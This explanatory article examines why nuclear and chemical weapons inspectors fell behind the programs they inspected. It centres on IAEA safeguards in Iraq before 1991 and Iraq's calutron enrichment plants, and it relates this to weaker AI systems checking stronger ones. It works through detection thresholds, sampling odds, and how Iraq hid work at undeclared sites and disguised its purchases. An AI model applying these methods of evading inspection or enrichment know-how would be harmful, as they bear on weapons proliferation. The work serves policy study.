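# Inspectors lagging the programs they inspect in nuclear and chemical arms control

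## How nuclear and chemical inspection works, and how inspectors fall behind

Arms inspection, or verification, is the work of checking whether a state keeps a promise not to build certain weapons. It draws on the state's own declarations, measurements, satellite images, intelligence from other governments, and visits by inspectors, which are its best-known part. Nuclear and chemical weapons each have a standing international inspectorate, but biological weapons do not, and much of what is known about inspecting for them comes from Iraq in the 1990s.

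Inspectors have several times fallen behind the states they inspected. They missed Iraq's nuclear weapons program in the 1980s, misjudged an Iraqi biological weapons plant a few years later, and in early 2003 could not show that Iraq had nothing left to hide. One of Iraq's main routes to bomb-grade uranium was a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned, so in that respect the program was cruder than the inspectors expected. These failures were mostly not cases of slow officials chasing a technically superior opponent. The reasons inspectors fell behind also matter for AI, because researchers now test whether a weaker AI system can check a stronger one.

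Doubts about inspection go back to its beginnings. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) recounts that the first resolution of the UN General Assembly proposed nuclear inspections in January 1946. Two months later, a board of American consultants warned that inspection of otherwise uncontrolled national programs "will not be an adequate safeguard". Governments later built a system fairly close to the one the board had warned against.

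### The inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and to check that nobody turned it to military use. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of four IAEA investigations, describes the agency as an independent organisation that reports to the UN, with a 35-member Board of Governors that judges whether states comply. The agency's system of checks is called safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material.

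IAEA inspectors routinely visit declared facilities. They can also request a "special inspection" elsewhere if they have reason to suspect nuclear work there, but they need the state's consent. If the state refuses, the agency cannot force entry and can only take the matter to the UN Security Council, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). As part of its routine work in 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

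In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and oversee their destruction. It gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy any relevant record and take samples out of the country, but Iraq obstructed it for years. The inspectors left in December 1998, hours before American and British bombing began, and UNSCOM ended amid allegations that US intelligence had used it to spy. The Council replaced it a year later with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out until November 2002, leaving them less than four months to work before the invasion of March 2003.

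The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has worked from The Hague since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. The convention bans chemical weapons outright. Members declare any chemical weapons and weapons plants they have, along with civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors check those declarations and watch as stocks are destroyed. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on the other's territory. The member states can take grave violations to the UN.

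### From a declaration to the Security Council

These bodies follow broadly similar procedures. A state submits a declaration, inspectors visit, analysts compare the declaration with the inspection results, someone reaches a finding, and a political body decides how to respond. The nuclear procedure is the most elaborate.

A state under full safeguards tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it, how it moves and how each facility is designed. Inspectors then compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and measure the material, and check seals and cameras. Routine inspections cover only "strategic points" in each facility (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). The agency agrees the procedures with the state and the operator beforehand.

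The analysis happens largely at headquarters and in laboratories. Its core is the material balance, a comparison of what came into a plant, what went out and what remains. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) grades irregularities by seriousness. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, and most have innocent causes. An anomaly is more serious. It is an unusual condition that might result from diversion (the removal of material from peaceful use) or that stops the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Refusing inspectors access they are entitled to can count as an anomaly. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes the whole process as an annual cycle that ends with a published conclusion for each state.

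*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* sets out the steps in the IAEA's statute when inspectors reach an adverse conclusion about a state. The inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board, and the Board makes a formal finding. The Board then has to report non-compliance to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Diversion "for purposes unknown" is enough for a finding, so the agency does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb, which Carlson and colleagues think would be impracticable. The Board may also act when the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place.

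Few cases get this far. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2022), counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year. The latest referral shows how political the final step is. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026), and reported it to the Security Council almost fifteen months later, on September 9, 2026. The vote to report Iran was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Governments cast these votes, though from outside such a delay can look like inspectors lagging.

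### Correct, complete, and two ways to be wrong

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. A declaration can be correct but incomplete, as when a warehouse's records match its stock exactly but the owner keeps a second, secret warehouse.

Checking completeness is much harder. The IAEA vouches for it only where a state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of the agency's summary, 137 states had both agreements in force in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 it could say this only of declared material. It was not accusing those 61 states, because it was still evaluating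 whether they had undeclared activities. That evaluation has no natural end. As the Office of Technology Assessment wrote, inspectors may be able to demonstrate a violation unambiguously, but "compliance can never be established definitively".

Inspectors can therefore err in two directions. They can miss a real violation, or they can accuse a state that has done nothing. For declared material the IAEA puts numbers on both risks. It generally sets the chance of a false alarm at around 1 percent. The chance of catching a real diversion is a matter of choice and effort, with common settings of 20, 50 and 90 percent. The number of items to check then follows from a formula:

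n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the risk inspectors accept of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to tamper with to divert the amount it needs. Take a store of 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a first bomb might take, so a state would have to empty at least four cans. If it empties four, inspectors who check 6 cans have about a 20 percent chance of finding one of them. They need to check 16 cans for a 50 percent chance, 44 for a 90 percent chance, and 97 to be certain. These figures assume that the instruments never mistake an empty can for a full one.

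Inspectors can't count cans in plants where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid, so measurement error matters much more. If the error on a plant's annual balance has a standard deviation of 2 kg, inspectors can keep false alarms at 1 percent by treating an apparent loss as suspicious only above about 4.7 kg. They would then catch a real loss of 8 kg about 95 times in 100. If the standard deviation is 8 kg, the threshold has to rise to nearly 19 kg, and inspectors would miss the same 8 kg loss about nine times in ten. They could catch more losses by lowering the threshold, but they would also accuse more honest operators.

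This arithmetic doesn't work for an undeclared plant, because the sampling formula requires N, the number of items, and inspectors can't count items in a building that hasn't been declared. When they assess whether a declaration is complete, they have to estimate both error rates by judgement, which can be badly wrong in either direction. In Iraq, inspectors missed a weapons program before 1991, and in 2003 several governments were sure the country had weapons that no longer existed.

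### Five shortages that look like lag

At least five different shortages can cause inspectors to find something late or never, though the usual explanation is that the state outpaced them. Fixing one shortage may do nothing about another.

Inspectors may lack the authority to visit a suspected site. In 1993 the IAEA had evidence that North Korea had made undeclared plutonium. The inspectors knew what they were looking for and roughly where it was, but North Korea refused to let them visit the suspected nuclear waste stores. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this lack of authority the most fundamental limit on the inspection system, because states decide how much sovereignty to give up.

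Inspectors may miss a technique because they do not know it, or because they know it but no longer expect anyone to use it. Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment, a method from the 1940s, is the standard example. Inspectors who look for modern equipment can overlook an obsolete process that a determined state is willing to pay for, even when they are not technically inferior to the program they inspect.

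Instruments can also be too imprecise. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the IAEA's usual accounting methods could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that reprocesses much more than about 100 tons of spent fuel annually. Reprocessing extracts the plutonium, which makes up very roughly 1 percent of spent fuel. A plant that processes 100 tons a year therefore separates about a ton of plutonium, and a 1 percent error in measuring a ton is 10 kg. Cameras, seals and design checks help, but nobody has found a good way to measure how much.

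Inspectors also need outside information about which buildings to visit. Before 1991 the IAEA could in principle have requested a special inspection in Iraq, but according to Carlson and colleagues it "lacked actionable, location-specific information". The agency depends heavily on what member states choose to share, because it is not an intelligence service.

Finally, an inspectorate can run short of skilled staff. From 1985, member states held the IAEA's budget to no real growth while its duties kept expanding. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the IAEA could not take on more work without becoming less effective.

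The importance of technique and instruments is disputed. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* compares the IAEA's investigations in Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Libya and concludes that the outcome depended on whether the state wanted to show that it was complying, and that technical capability was "never the limiting factor". Inspectors finished reasonably quickly in South Africa and Libya, which wanted to show compliance, while the work in Iraq and North Korea dragged on or stayed unfinished.

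That is good evidence about investigations already under way, but weaker evidence about how inspectors come to suspect a program in the first place. According to the same book, routine safeguards had uncovered none of the weapons programs in Iraq, South Africa and Libya. A war exposed Iraq's program, a confession exposed South Africa's, and secret negotiations exposed Libya's. Before those events, the IAEA lacked the tips and, in Iraq's case, the expectation that would have helped it know what to look for. So a state's willingness is probably a better explanation of how an inspection ends than of why one starts late.

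The match between cases and shortages below is approximate, since most cases involved more than one.

| Case | Main shortage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites before 1991 | Outside information | Missed violation |
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | Knowledge of the technique | Missed violation |
| Al Hakam, Iraq's biological weapons plant | Outside information | Violation confirmed years late |
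| North Korea's plutonium, 1992–93 | Authority | Violation found, extent unknown |
| Iraq's supposed weapons, 2003 | Outside information | False accusation by governments |
| Syria's chemical declaration | Authority | Lasting doubt, no proof |
| Large reprocessing plants | Instruments | Risk of a missed violation |
| IAEA duties under a frozen budget | Skilled staff | Thinner checking |

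## IAEA safeguards before 1991, which checked only declared material

Iraq accepted full IAEA safeguards in 1972, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. They checked Iraq's declared material again in November 1990, three months after the invasion of Kuwait. A British minister told parliament that the IAEA had concluded that all material under safeguards could be accounted for (Hansard, 1990). Nothing found since contradicts that. Yet Iraq also had a secret weapons program, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), an account by two members of the postwar inspection teams, puts its staff at an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

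### The standard agreement, step by step

The inspectors worked under an agreement based on the IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs such an agreement accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory, which broadly means its uranium, thorium and plutonium. The safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a significant quantity in good time, and to deter the state from trying. The word "all" became important in later arguments because nearly every procedure in the document starts from material the state has itself reported.

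The state first sets up a national accounting system. It sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility that handles any. It divides its facilities into "material balance areas", zones small enough for staff to measure everything that enters or leaves. The state must report any change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happens. It also takes a physical inventory periodically and reports the resulting balance. Safeguards don't apply to uranium mining or ore processing, and a state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to a kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium's weight discounted according to its enrichment.

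Inspectors then check these accounts, a job the Office of Technology Assessment compared to auditing a bank. They compare records, watch staff take samples and calibrate instruments, and collect duplicate samples for the agency's own laboratory. They can also arrange their own measurements. The agency never had the money to measure everything independently. Around 1995 its yearly safeguards budget was about $70 million for some 900 installations, while the builders of one large reprocessing plant in Japan expected to spend tens of millions of dollars on safeguards equipment alone.

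Seals and cameras supplement the measurements. Inspectors who weigh and seal a can of plutonium do not have to weigh it again a year later if the seal is unbroken, and a camera over a storage pond can show whether anyone moved the fuel between visits. But the agency may install seals or cameras only where its detailed arrangements with the state provide for them.

The agreement also limits inspections. Each year, a reactor gets at most 50 inspector-days, and a site with very little material gets one routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput in kilograms. A plant with 8,000 kg a year could receive up to about 2,680 inspector-days, enough to keep two inspectors there around the clock. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at plutonium plants and a week's notice at most other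 places, and the notice includes their names and the places they will visit. The state can reject individual inspectors and send escorts with the rest. The agency may make some routine visits unannounced, but it is still supposed to tell the state roughly when to expect them.

### How measurement error limits the material balance

For each material balance area, the IAEA has to state how much material it cannot account for and how accurate that figure is. The sum is simple:

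unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 390 kg in its tanks and stores at the end. The unaccounted amount is 300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 390 = 10 kg. That is more than a significant quantity, but it doesn't mean that anyone stole a bomb's worth of plutonium, because instruments misread and plutonium clings to the insides of pipes. Even without theft, the unaccounted amount at a real plant is almost never exactly zero, and its size depends on how well the plant can measure.

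If the uncertainty on a yearly flow of 8,000 kg is 1 percent, the balance has a standard error of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Random errors largely cancel over a year. If the plant measures the plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each reading is off by about 1 percent in a random direction, the yearly total is uncertain by only 4 kg. But if a badly calibrated tank makes every reading 1 percent too high, the errors add up to 80 kg. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, IAEA experts acknowledged in the 1990s that biases of more than 1 percent, about ten times the target, persisted in measurements of plutonium solutions. So 80 kg is a realistic figure for a plant that relies on a single yearly balance.

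The office's calculations agree closely. It assumed that spent fuel contains 0.8 percent plutonium, so a plant that processes 800 tons of fuel a year handles 6,400 kg of plutonium, and a standard error of 1 percent is 64 kg. It calculated that a loss must be 3.3 standard errors for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it with a 5 percent false alarm rate. To hold false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors above zero, and a loss must exceed that level by another 1.645 to trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time. For the 800-ton plant, the detectable loss is 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities. For a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, it would be about 264 kg.

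The problem grows with the size of the plant. The amounts below follow from the office's error figures for three typical plants.

| Spent fuel per year | Plutonium per year | Loss caught 95% of the time, 1% error | Same, 0.2% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tons | 240 kg | 8 kg | 1.6 kg |
| 100 tons | 800 kg | 26 kg | 5 kg |
| 800 tons | 6,400 kg | 211 kg | 42 kg |

Ordinary accounting can just about detect the loss of one significant quantity at the smallest plant, but at the largest, a loss of about five bombs' worth of material could go undetected even if measurements were five times better.

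The agency knew about this and adjusted its standards accordingly. Until the mid-1980s, its accounting goal for reprocessing plants was 8 kg or 3.3 percent of yearly throughput, whichever was larger, which for a throughput of 8,000 kg is again 264 kg. No plant that large was under full IAEA safeguards before 1991, because the big ones were in nuclear-weapon states, which don't have to accept them. The largest plant under full safeguards, at Tokai in Japan, could process about 90 tons of fuel a year. Under the same rule, its goal would have been around 24 kg, or three significant quantities. The data on measurement errors were also often so poor that inspectors seldom had firm grounds to dispute an operator's figures.

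Experts disagree about how much these errors help a state that wants to cheat. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) pointed out that reprocessing plants typically fail to account for 0.5 to 1 percent of what passes through them, and concluded that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. The Office of Technology Assessment had objected to this kind of reasoning ten years earlier, because errors go both ways. A state that removes 80 kg may hope that the instruments will read 80 kg too high and hide the theft, but they could just as easily read 80 kg too low, and then the books would show 160 kg missing. No state could plan on an error in its favor, because it can't know in advance which way the error will go.

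The objection works well for large thefts but not for small ones. At a very large plant, where the yearly balance has a standard error of 80 kg, the alarm goes off when about 132 kg appears to be missing. A theft of 80 kg would set it off about 26 times in 100, and many governments would hesitate at those odds. A theft of 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would set it off about 6 times in 100, barely more than the 5 times in 100 it goes off when nothing has been taken. The yearly balance therefore gives almost no protection against a theft that small.

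### Sampling, and the site nobody declared

For separate items such as sealed cans, the sampling formula given earlier rests on a close approximation. If inspectors check n of N items and the state has falsified D of them, the exact chance of catching at least one fake is:

P = 1 − (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with one fraction for each of the D falsified items

Suppose inspectors check 20 items out of 100 and the state has falsified 5. The chance that all five escape is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or 0.32, where each fraction is the chance that one more fake is among the unchecked items. Inspectors therefore catch the fraud with probability 0.68 by opening only a fifth of the items, provided that the state can't guess which ones they will choose.

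But all of this assumes that the state cheats in the store the inspectors are checking. If there is a 90 percent chance that it cheats at an undeclared site, where no inspector goes, the overall chance of catching it is 0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0, or about 0.07. Opening all 100 cans would raise that only to 0.10. If inspectors still opened only 20 cans but also had a one-in-ten chance of finding the undeclared site, it would rise to about 0.16.

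The 90 percent is an assumption, but the history of nuclear weapons makes it plausible. A witness in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* said that "so far, no country has made a bomb at a declared site." The Office of Technology Assessment listed India, Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and South Africa as states that had made their weapon material at undeclared facilities, although only Iraq had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to.

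Checks on declared material may still have been worthwhile, since states may have built secret plants partly because inspectors were watching the open ones. If the IAEA had stopped checking the declared sites, cheating there would have become more attractive and the 90 percent would have fallen. But the arithmetic shows that, by then, doing more of the same checks added very little.

The IAEA's rules tied inspection effort to the amount of nuclear material in a country, so much of the effort went to Japan, West Germany and Canada, which had large civilian nuclear industries and caused little worry. The agency's statute forbade it to discriminate between members, which made it hard to concentrate on suspicious ones. In 1979 the agency fully met only 27 percent of its own inspection goals, and 60 percent of those for material directly usable in weapons. By 1984 these figures had risen to 53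 and 71 percent.

### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, two smaller research reactors, one French and one Soviet, continued to operate there. According to Davis and Kay, the IAEA inspected both. On the same site, Iraqi scientists built several generations of equipment for enriching uranium electromagnetically. Routine inspections gave the IAEA no access to the buildings that housed this equipment, because Iraq hadn't declared any nuclear material in them.

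In a recollection published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, an inspector from the first mission after the 1991 war said the team had permission to use one overhead picture of Tuwaitha for its briefing. The picture showed a huge development area behind the site's earth embankments "that no one had touched before". Iraq's postwar declaration, of April 1991, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the only nuclear material in the declaration was what Iraq had already declared under safeguards. Iraq left out much larger amounts that it had secretly bought or made, none of which was directly usable in weapons.

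Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told a US Senate hearing shortly after the Israeli raid that the agency actively discouraged curiosity about the other buildings. He said an inspector had to prepare himself to "ignore the many signs that may indicate the presence of clandestine activities" next to the reactor he was inspecting. This is one man's testimony, given at a hearing about a raid that many governments had condemned, and it concerns the years before most of Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha. It gained some support in 1992, when the trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* quoted an unnamed IAEA official as saying of inspectors' training that "we may have been too narrow".

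Iraq also cheated in a small way at one of the inspected reactors. Its scientists extracted a little plutonium from the Soviet reactor's fuel in laboratories that the IAEA knew about. The Office of Technology Assessment put the amount at just over 2 grams, and Davis and Kay put it at 3 grams. The IAEA had exempted this fuel from safeguards, and the office judged that the extraction was not technically a violation if Iraq did it as a civilian experiment. The scientists then secretly irradiated uranium that Iraq had never declared, apparently using a model fuel bundle that the supplier had meant for display. That yielded about 3 grams of plutonium and clearly broke the agreement.

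Five or six grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, and no material balance would have caught it. The undeclared uranium never appeared in the accounts, so they balanced without it. A camera running continuously in the reactor hall might have recorded someone loading the extra fuel, but the rules did not require full-time cameras at small research reactors. There was some logic to that, because at the rates the Office of Technology Assessment gives for research reactors, a 5-megawatt reactor running three quarters of the time would need between six and twelve years to make 8 kg of plutonium. The experiment mattered mainly because it gave Iraq's chemists practice and showed that Iraq was willing to cheat in a building that inspectors visited.

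Iraq's most dangerous plan for Tuwaitha involved declared material, the highly enriched uranium supplied as reactor fuel, which the IAEA checked regularly. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a "crash program" to turn this uranium into a weapon, according to exportcontrols.info. Iraqi officials later admitted to UN inspectors that they had intended to divert all of it after the routine inspection of November 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. They planned to enrich some of it further and have the metal ready for a weapon by April 1991. The war started in January 1991, and Iraq never completed the plan.

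The IAEA's November finding was therefore true but of little use as a warning. The agency estimates, according to Cochran, that a well-prepared state needs 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, one to three weeks if it starts from a uranium compound, and one to three months if it starts from fuel that has been in a reactor. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of unused material within a month and of irradiated material within three, but it has often inspected less frequently than these goals imply. If Iraq's plan had worked, inspectors would probably have found the uranium missing on their next visit, but by then Iraq might already have made it into a weapon.

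### The authority that went unused

The IAEA could request special inspections beyond the usual places if it considered the information it had from the state "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". These inspections had no fixed limit, but the agency had to consult the state and obtain its consent. In urgent cases, the Board of Governors could call on the state to act without delay. Before 1991 the IAEA had never carried out a special inspection at an undeclared site.

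Davis and Kay offer the usual defence, that the IAEA's job was to safeguard declared nuclear material and it did so. No member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is on record as requesting a special inspection in Iraq or supplying information that would justify one. Kay had earlier been the agency's director of evaluation, so this is partly an insider's view, but other evidence supports it. The IAEA said at the time that its conclusions covered only declared material and that it could not rule out secret plants. Even governments on its Board that strongly supported the treaty disliked intrusive inspections, because stricter rules would apply to them too.

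The agreement did, however, give the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure safeguards on all material in peaceful nuclear activities, with no exception for undeclared material. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the agency had long had the authority to inspect undeclared sites but had done "virtually nothing" with it, mainly because it lacked political support. The agency also had no precise information about where to look, partly because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay think that governments would not have offered the IAEA intelligence before the war, and that it would probably have turned down any they did offer.

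An article by the IAEA in its own magazine later argued that Iraq could not have developed most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had already had the powers of the 1997 Additional Protocol. This is compatible with the view that inspectors had enough authority all along, because their earlier power was harder to use. Before 1991 the IAEA could ask to see an undeclared building only by telling a government that it found the government's information inadequate, which comes close to an accusation. Under the protocol, inspectors can routinely ask for access to other buildings on a declared nuclear site. The IAEA depends on the goodwill of its members, so it will use a routine power far more readily than one that starts a diplomatic quarrel.

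It is hard to say whether a special inspection would have exposed Iraq. The required consultation ruled out a surprise visit, so Iraq would have had time to move equipment or invent a cover story, and inspectors might not have recognised what they saw. Iraq could also have refused. But the agency would have learned something from a refusal, or from an evasive answer to a simple question about what went on in the buildings beside the reactors. As far as the published record shows, nobody at the IAEA formally asked. Before the war, the agency also knew of no serious violation anywhere that might have prompted it to ask, which is unsurprising given how little it had looked beyond declared sites.

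On balance, the defence is convincing for the inspectors, who were instructed to check declared material and mostly did so competently. It is much less convincing for the agency's directors and the governments on the Board, who had settled on a narrow reading of a broad text. In February 1992, without changing the standard agreement, the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could make special inspections to ensure that a state had placed all its nuclear material under safeguards. It also declared that the duty to consult did not ultimately let a state refuse.

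## Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment, an old method no one was looking for

Even if Iraq had let IAEA inspectors into the closed buildings at Tuwaitha in the 1980s, they might not have understood what they saw. From 1982, Iraqi physicists there were redeveloping a machine that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Most specialists no longer considered it a route to a weapon. By 1990 Iraq was installing it in a full-sized plant, and as far as the published record shows, nobody outside Iraq worked out the plant's purpose until after the Gulf War.

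### How a calutron works, and why experts dismissed it

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. The two are chemically almost identical, so enrichment has to rely on their difference in mass. A calutron (from "California University Cyclotron") gives uranium atoms in a vapour an electric charge and accelerates them into a beam, which a magnetic field bends into an arc. The field bends the paths of heavier atoms less, so the two isotopes land in slightly different places, where separate collectors catch them.

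The difference is tiny. If the atoms have the same charge and energy, the radius of the arc grows with the square root of the mass:

radius for uranium-238 ÷ radius for uranium-235 = √(238/235) ≈ 1.006

A thin beam can separate the isotopes almost completely in one pass, but it produces too little. Charged atoms repel one another, so a stronger beam spreads out, and with a gap of only 0.6 percent the two isotopes soon overlap. A plant therefore needs many machines and very large magnets, and its staff must keep stopping the machines to remove the product and load more uranium.

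The United States ran hundreds of calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1944 and 1945. It stopped using them to make bomb material once gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, was working. Details of the calutron were published openly between 1946 and 1956, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008). Laboratories in several countries kept using small electromagnetic separators to make pure isotopes for research. But a 1983 book on enrichment and proliferation, which Erkman and colleagues otherwise praise, called the calutron "no longer a viable process" for enriching uranium.

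That was a fair commercial judgement, because a calutron plant could not compete on price with other ways of making reactor fuel. But a government ready to spend billions on a few kilograms of bomb material can ignore the price. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the British-trained physicist who led Iraq's program, later described how Iraq compared enrichment methods in the second half of 1981. Calutrons were bulky, required intricate chemistry and would be uneconomical for a large output. But the published literature covered them reasonably well, Iraq could build them with its existing skills, and they needed only two stages to reach bomb grade. Gaseous diffusion would have needed about 3,500 stages and a barrier that Iraq would have had to invent. Iraq also had cheap electricity, including large hydroelectric capacity that was idle much of the time.

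### The plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's whole nuclear program may have cost $5 to 10 billion between 1981 and 1991, including equipment and roughly 27,000 staff. An estimated $2 to 3 billion of this went into a calutron plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 km north of Baghdad. A Yugoslav firm built the plant's buildings to Iraqi specifications, and Iraq then used the same plans for a duplicate at Ash Sharqat in the north.

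The main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 first-stage separators. A smaller building was apparently meant for the second stage, which would finish the enrichment. If the plant had worked as designed, it would have produced 15 to 30 kg a year of uranium enriched to more than 90 percent, enough for one or two bombs.

When the bombing started in January 1991, Tarmiya had 8 separators in operation and 17 in assembly. Iraq later declared that the plant had made about 600 g of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 percent. That amount contains about 24 g of uranium-235, compared with around 14 kg in 15 kg of bomb-grade uranium. Iraq had made less than about a gram of uranium enriched above 10 percent, and it had never tested the second-stage separator.

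### Ordinary parts and outdated estimates

Export controls in the 1980s covered specialised steels and machines for centrifuges, but nothing a calutron required. According to Davis and Kay, any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics. The magnets were harder to disguise, since each weighed over 50 tons with its coil. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron cores from Europe as crude castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops machined them to their final shape. The IAEA established what the cores were for only later, when it compared a drawing from the European foundry with one it had obtained in Iraq.

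Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have exposed the program. A single order for rough iron or vacuum pumps means little. To see a pattern, an analyst would have had to gather orders from several companies and countries, and probably also to have calutrons in mind already. Iraq also depended less on imports for this program than a buyer of finished equipment would have. A United Nations report from the summer of 1991 found that Iraq's own heavy workshops could have produced separator parts at the rate Iraq had declared.

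Expert estimates of what calutrons could do were also out of date. Iraqi engineers had added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing, which made the machines more reliable and shortened the stops between batches. Davis and Kay report that this let the machines run more than half the time, and they consider the failure to foresee such gains an important reason experts misjudged the method. The new plant at Tarmiya had not yet achieved these gains, though, and one of its separators was available only 15 to 25 percent of the time.

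Leslie Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams, objected to the word "obsolete" for much the same reason. Thorne (1992) argued in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that computers and huge particle accelerators could transform the process for anyone who did not mind the cost. Jafar had worked on accelerators in Britain and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

Analysts also worried little about calutrons because they generally assumed that an industrial calutron plant would be very hard to hide. But Tarmiya had no air defences or multiple rings of fencing, so it did not look like a secret weapons plant. Inspectors learned only later that the whole surrounding area was a military zone closed to outsiders. During the war, coalition analysts marked Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile factory. Early on, an American plane diverted from another mission fired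 a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out. The coalition concluded that the site was important and, still without having identified what it was bombing, destroyed it and Ash Sharqat in large air raids.

### The discovery in 1991

When postwar inspectors arrived in Iraq in May 1991, one of their first aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge program, because governments had told the IAEA about one. They found the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha stripped and wrecked, some apparently damaged further after the bombing. Iraq said the Tarmiya site was for making electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that it had drawn a huge amount of power through rows of identical electrical cabinets, which did not fit that explanation. The buildings did not suit centrifuges or missiles either.

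An Iraqi defector who fled the country during the first team's visit said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Overhead images showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs outside Tuwaitha and taken them away just after the inspectors left. Experts who had worked on calutrons in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya. With their help and the defector's testimony, the inspectors realised that the discs were probably parts of calutron magnets.

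The second team, which reached Iraq in late June, set out to find the discs. On June 23 it tracked equipment to a military site at Abu Ghraib. Guards kept the team out, but it photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery moving inside. Three days later, after UN protests, Iraq let the team in, but the compound was empty.

The inspectors gave no warning before their next attempt, on June 28, at a military transport compound near Fallujah. Guards again stopped them at the gate but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove a long way around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnet parts, many of which the drivers hadn't had time to cover properly. Iraqi security men fired at them and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. Iraq later offered a different convoy for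 inspection, and the team spent two days documenting that the photographed equipment was not in it.

On July 7, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared its electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, but still denied having tried to build a bomb. In September, inspectors raided two buildings in Baghdad and found designs, progress reports and staff records from the weapons program. Iraqi forces detained the team in a parking lot for four days before letting it leave with copies. The inspectors eventually sent some 70,000 pages to Vienna. Iraq had already admitted to the calutrons, and these documents showed that it wanted the uranium for weapons.

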